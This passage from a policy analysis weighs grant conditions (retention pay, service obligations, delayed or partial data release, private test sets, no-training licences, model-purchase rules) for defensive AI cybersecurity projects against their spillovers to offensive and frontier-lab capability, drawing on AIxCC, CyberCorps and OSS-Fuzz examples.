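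The estimate is more reliable for ranking projects than for judging one alone. Suppose two projects have the same defensive gain and the same number of engineers, who learn similar skills. If the engineers have a 20% chance of moving to general models or attack tools in one project and a 5% chance in the other, the first has four times the talent spillover. That ratio is the same whether a year of an engineer's work advances offensive capability by six minutes or six hours. But if one project mainly trains people and the other mainly publishes data, the ranking depends on how much trained people advance offensive capability compared with published data, which is uncertain.

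Finally, a funder can ask what would have to be true for the grant to do harm. In the middle case, a year of work by a trained engineer would have to bring offence forward by more than about two hours. Nobody can measure that directly, but a funder can find out how many people already have the skill, how long employers take to fill such jobs, and where members of earlier teams went next. The grant is probably safe on this count if thousands of people have the skill, but if only a few dozen do, the talent spillover could outweigh the defensive benefit even if the other assumptions are roughly right.

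## Grant terms that reduce spillovers and what they cost

A funder worried about a project's spillovers can still fund it with conditions on staff, data and purchases. Most of these conditions also make the project less useful to defenders. We can use the hypothetical $10 million project to estimate roughly how much usefulness is worth giving up to reduce spillovers. In its middle case, the defensive gain was 8.8 hours.

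| Spillover that a condition halves | Reduction in spillover (hours) | Loss of defensive gain that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 11% |
| Published dataset | 0.38 | 4% |
| Model access | 0.006 | 0.07% |

The dataset figure accounts for the fact that the overlap between people and data also shrinks. All three percentages depend on the example's guesses, but they suggest that conditions on staff can justify the highest cost and conditions on purchases almost none.

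### Longer posts, retention pay and hiring from the labs

Funders can pay engineers to stay, but they can rarely forbid them to change jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

Longer posts can reduce spillovers because they absorb more lab work and because the skills they teach may lose value to labs in the meantime. The new graduate in the earlier example spent two years on a defensive project, which absorbed 0.1 of a year of lab work and later added 0.96. A four-year post would absorb 0.2. If the graduate's skill lost half its value to a lab during the extra two years because more people had learned it, the added lab work would fall to 0.48 of a year and the net spillover would fall from 0.86 to 0.28.

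AIxCC set aside little money for putting its systems to real use, equal to less than 5% of the prize money. A larger fund, spread over several years, might have kept more engineers working on the systems. Defenders would also have gained, because the teams stopped maintaining most of the systems.

Retention pay is harder to justify. If a project spends its whole fixed budget on salaries, a 25% raise means it can employ eight engineers instead of ten. If the defensive gain shrinks in proportion, defenders lose about 1.8 hours in the middle case. If the higher pay also halves each engineer's chance of moving to work on general models or attack tools, the talent spillover falls by only 1.2 hours, from 2 to 0.8. But if the skill is so rare that an engineer's year is worth 5 hours to offence instead of half an hour, the same policy cuts the talent spillover by 12 hours.

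Recruiting from frontier labs reduces spillover the most per person hired. In the earlier examples, one senior engineer from a lab offset the spillover from almost two new graduates. But people from these labs are expensive to hire, and a project that hires only them trains no new defenders.

### Service obligations

Some governments pay for training on condition that trainees work for them afterwards. The largest relevant example is CyberCorps, a US scholarship scheme for cybersecurity students. According to NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026), students receive up to three years of support and must then work for the same length of time, mostly in government. They must start this work within 18 months of graduating and finish within five years, or repay the money.

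By October 2025, 4,724 of 4,959 graduates had found a qualifying job, a placement rate of 95.3%. That rate excludes 410 graduates who were still looking within the time limit, and including them lowers it to 88%. Both figures can include graduates who took a qualifying job and left early, so neither is a completion rate. NSF lists 293 of the scheme's 6,146 recipients, or about 5%, as repaying, including 123 who never graduated.

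The obligation seems to postpone moves to industry more than it prevents them. In a survey of 440 people who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, 48% had spent less than three years in their first post, though some may have moved to other government jobs. One graduate, Dan Guido, served at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and then founded Trail of Bits, which later came second in AIxCC. Another, Elizabeth Schweinsberg, spent nine years at Facebook and Google before joining the agency that runs Medicare. Both are in the scheme's hall of fame, so they are not typical, but they show that some graduates still work on defence after leaving government.

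Some government work is offensive. The scheme's largest employer, the National Security Agency, has hired 846 graduates. It breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026) quotes an email about preparing students to manage AI agents that carry out "complex defensive and offensive tasks at machine speed". A funder who trusts the US government may accept this, but the obligation then controls who gains offensive skill and doesn't prevent them from gaining it.

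In 2025, agencies including NASA cancelled job offers to CyberCorps students during cuts to the federal workforce, according to Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025). CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reports that students left without the promised jobs could owe hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fairer condition would cancel the debt if the funder could not offer suitable work.

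Military training is a closer match for AIxCC, because it gives expensive skills to people who already have jobs. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that the US Navy and Air Force require three more years of service after long, costly courses in advanced cyber operations. Auditors found that the Army and Marine Corps had little or no guidance on such requirements, so they might lose people soon after training them.

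### Delayed release and withheld parts

Security teams already delay publishing details of flaws to protect users until a fix is ready. Under Google OSS-Fuzz's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, a report becomes public after 90 days or when the developers release a fix, whichever comes first. Developers can get up to 14 more days if they have scheduled a fix. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, waits another 30 days after a fix to give people time to install it.

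Delays this short do almost nothing to limit training. Xiaomi drew on an archive that went back years, so a 90-day hold would have withheld only the newest records. Even a long delay helps only until a developer can build an equivalent dataset.

Long delays can also hurt defenders. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps potential victims uninformed. ARVO could find unfixed flaws only because it had access to OSS-Fuzz's old records.

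Another option is to publish a description of each flaw and its repair but withhold what turns the record into a training task: the runnable software, the input that triggers the flaw and the automatic check. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) show in *CyberGym-E2E* how much of this others can rebuild. They discarded about half of their initial OSS-Fuzz flaws because the repairs were unclear, leaving about 1,400, and got working builds for about 1,200 of these. A coding agent then found and ran the developers' tests for about 800, and human experts accepted 615 of the results. Later runs raised the total to 920 flaws in 139 projects.

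A university-led team could therefore rebuild the software and the checks with an agent's help, though it lost many flaws in the process. It did not have to rebuild the triggering inputs, which OSS-Fuzz had published, and some of its data came ready-made from ARVO and CyberGym. The inputs are small (the median is 523 bytes), but they once took experts hours to recreate. A developer with a model as good as Xiaomi's can now recreate most of them, so withholding them mainly slows weaker developers.

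A funder who withholds the inputs from the public should still require the project to send them to maintainers at once.

### Private test sets and licences that forbid training

A project that publishes tests for AI models can keep some of the tasks private. This protects the hidden tasks as long as the organisation running the test controls them, but test-makers often need money or computing power from the labs they test. Epoch AI kept problems private in FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

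Private tasks also get less scrutiny. Xiaomi was able to examine the tasks in CyberGym and found some that it considered faulty. Defenders who rely on a private test have to trust that someone else has looked for such errors.

A licence that forbids training hinders defenders less, because they can still read and run everything. But it works only if developers notice it and choose to comply. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, contains a unique string of characters so that developers can filter it out of their training data. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, even though the company was trying to keep them out, and it excluded the tests from its results.

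Labs have trouble enforcing such terms themselves. Their contracts generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, yet the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that several government agencies help labs counter this practice. A small charity would be even less able to detect a violation or pay for a lawsuit. It may also have little to sue over, since copyright probably doesn't cover a few hundred bytes that a fuzzer generated. A no-training licence is still worth using because it costs little, but a funder should not count on it to stop a determined developer.

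### Conditions on buying models

A funder can require a harness that works with several models, so that a project can switch when a cheaper one is good enough. OSS-CRS, the shared platform for AIxCC's systems, already lets users switch models and cap their spending. But switching from one frontier lab to another only changes which lab gets the money.

Running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on the project's own computers ends the payments to AI companies. Such models trail the most capable ones by some months, so defenders would lose some capability. Also, if the project publishes a harness that works well with an open-weight model, attackers can use the two together without a company monitoring them or filtering their requests.

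These conditions do little to reduce spillovers. In the middle case, the project's entire $1 million of model access brings offence forward by 45 seconds. If a weaker model made the project 1% less effective, defenders would lose about five minutes. Spending caps protect the project's budget but barely limit spillovers. Likewise, the main reason to use a small specialised model for routine steps is to save money.

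Publicity may matter more than the purchases. A funder can ask a project to report what older tools achieve on the same task. Zhang and colleagues did this by running an ordinary fuzzer on AIxCC's planted flaws. Such a comparison discourages people from crediting the model with the whole result, and it burdens defenders very little.

### Tracking staff and outputs

A funder can't tell whether its conditions on staff are working unless it knows where people go. CyberCorps shows how hard this is to track, even with a legal duty to report. In *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), GAO, Congress's auditor, found that graduates confirmed their employment only at the start and end of their service, although the law required it every year. After that, the government relied on surveys with response rates of 32% to 50%. Officials did not penalise people who ignored the surveys, and had no legal power to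 penalise anyone who had finished their service.

NSF (2023) then formally required yearly proof of employment during the service period. The government also upgraded its records to show how long people stay in their first jobs, but too late for the January 2026 report, which still relied on surveys more than three years after the audit.

A funder can more easily track where staff go after a single ten-person project. It can ask the project's leader, when the grant ends and again two years later, where each person works and whether the new job involves general models or attack tools. Staff should agree to this in advance, and the funder should publish only totals across several projects, because readers could identify individuals in a team of ten.

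Tracking data and software is less reliable. A project can ask people to register before downloading, but anyone who registers can pass on a copy. Xiaomi's use of OSS-Fuzz is public knowledge only because Xiaomi described it. Searching model developers' papers for the dataset's name is cheap, but it will find only the companies that disclose their use.

### What funders ask for now

No funder of defensive AI appears to have published a screen for indirect spillovers. Funders seldom reveal how they judge applications, so some may consider these spillovers privately. The conditions they do publish mostly favour openness, as DARPA's did in AIxCC.

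NSF's 2026 call, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, adds AI to the CyberCorps scheme it succeeds. It offers up to $2.5 million for a scholarship project and $500,000 for an educational one. Only the scholarship students must work for the government. The call encourages the educational projects to share datasets and AI models, and it measures their success partly by how many participants are hired into science and technology jobs. A participant who joined a frontier lab could therefore count as a success. The call's stated goals and measures do not include avoiding gains to general models.

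Labs that subsidise defenders have even less reason to screen for these spillovers, because they are among the companies that benefit.

Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* recommends two questions from Jason Matheny, who once ran the US intelligence agencies' research funder: how long would a rival country take to turn a new technology into a weapon after learning about it, and how long would a well-funded terrorist group take? These are good questions about dual use, but they would not catch an engineer's move to a frontier lab. A 2022 questionnaire by the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika comes closer to covering spillovers. It asks researchers whether their safety work also advances general capabilities, though it is mainly about research results, not staff or purchases.

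*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, judges proposals by five criteria, including whether they avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and avoid putting cautious labs at a disadvantage. A defensive project could meet all five and still train people who go on to work for AI labs. However, if automated AI research became too dangerous, the plan would encourage labs to move researchers and computing power into safety, protective technology and wider use of existing models.

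### The case against restrictions

The simplest objection is that defenders need more access. Moulange writes that many colleagues working on pandemic preparedness have had no special access to AI from any major company, and that some academics went months without models that reason step by step. Extra approvals and secrecy would add to these delays. In software, each day's delay in getting a full report to a maintainer delays the repair by a day.

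Restrictions also affect some defenders more than others. A large bank can pay for private tools, but university researchers, volunteer maintainers and small hospitals depend more on free ones. Giving only vetted defenders access to a tool would keep it from some attackers, but it would also exclude small organisations that lack the time to apply.

Conditions on staff may drive away the applicants a project most needs, because the best engineers have other offers. Nobody seems to have measured this for defensive AI. CyberCorps continued to attract students for two decades despite its service obligation, but students who need tuition money have fewer alternatives than experienced engineers. By the table's figures, a condition that halved the talent spillover would do more harm than good if losing the best engineers cut the project's defensive gain by more than 11%.

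Determined developers can also rebuild much of what a funder withholds, as Shi and colleagues did with test environments. Withholding records that took years to collect could delay developers for longer, but defenders would find those records just as hard to replace.

A funder may do better with conditions that increase the defensive gain than with conditions that reduce spillovers. Moulange suggests checking that the intended users want a tool, giving them early versions, and measuring how much it helps them, ideally in randomised trials. In the middle case, raising the share of harm the project prevents from 0.1% to 0.12% would be worth about 1.8 hours, while halving both the talent and data spillovers would save about 1.4 hours.
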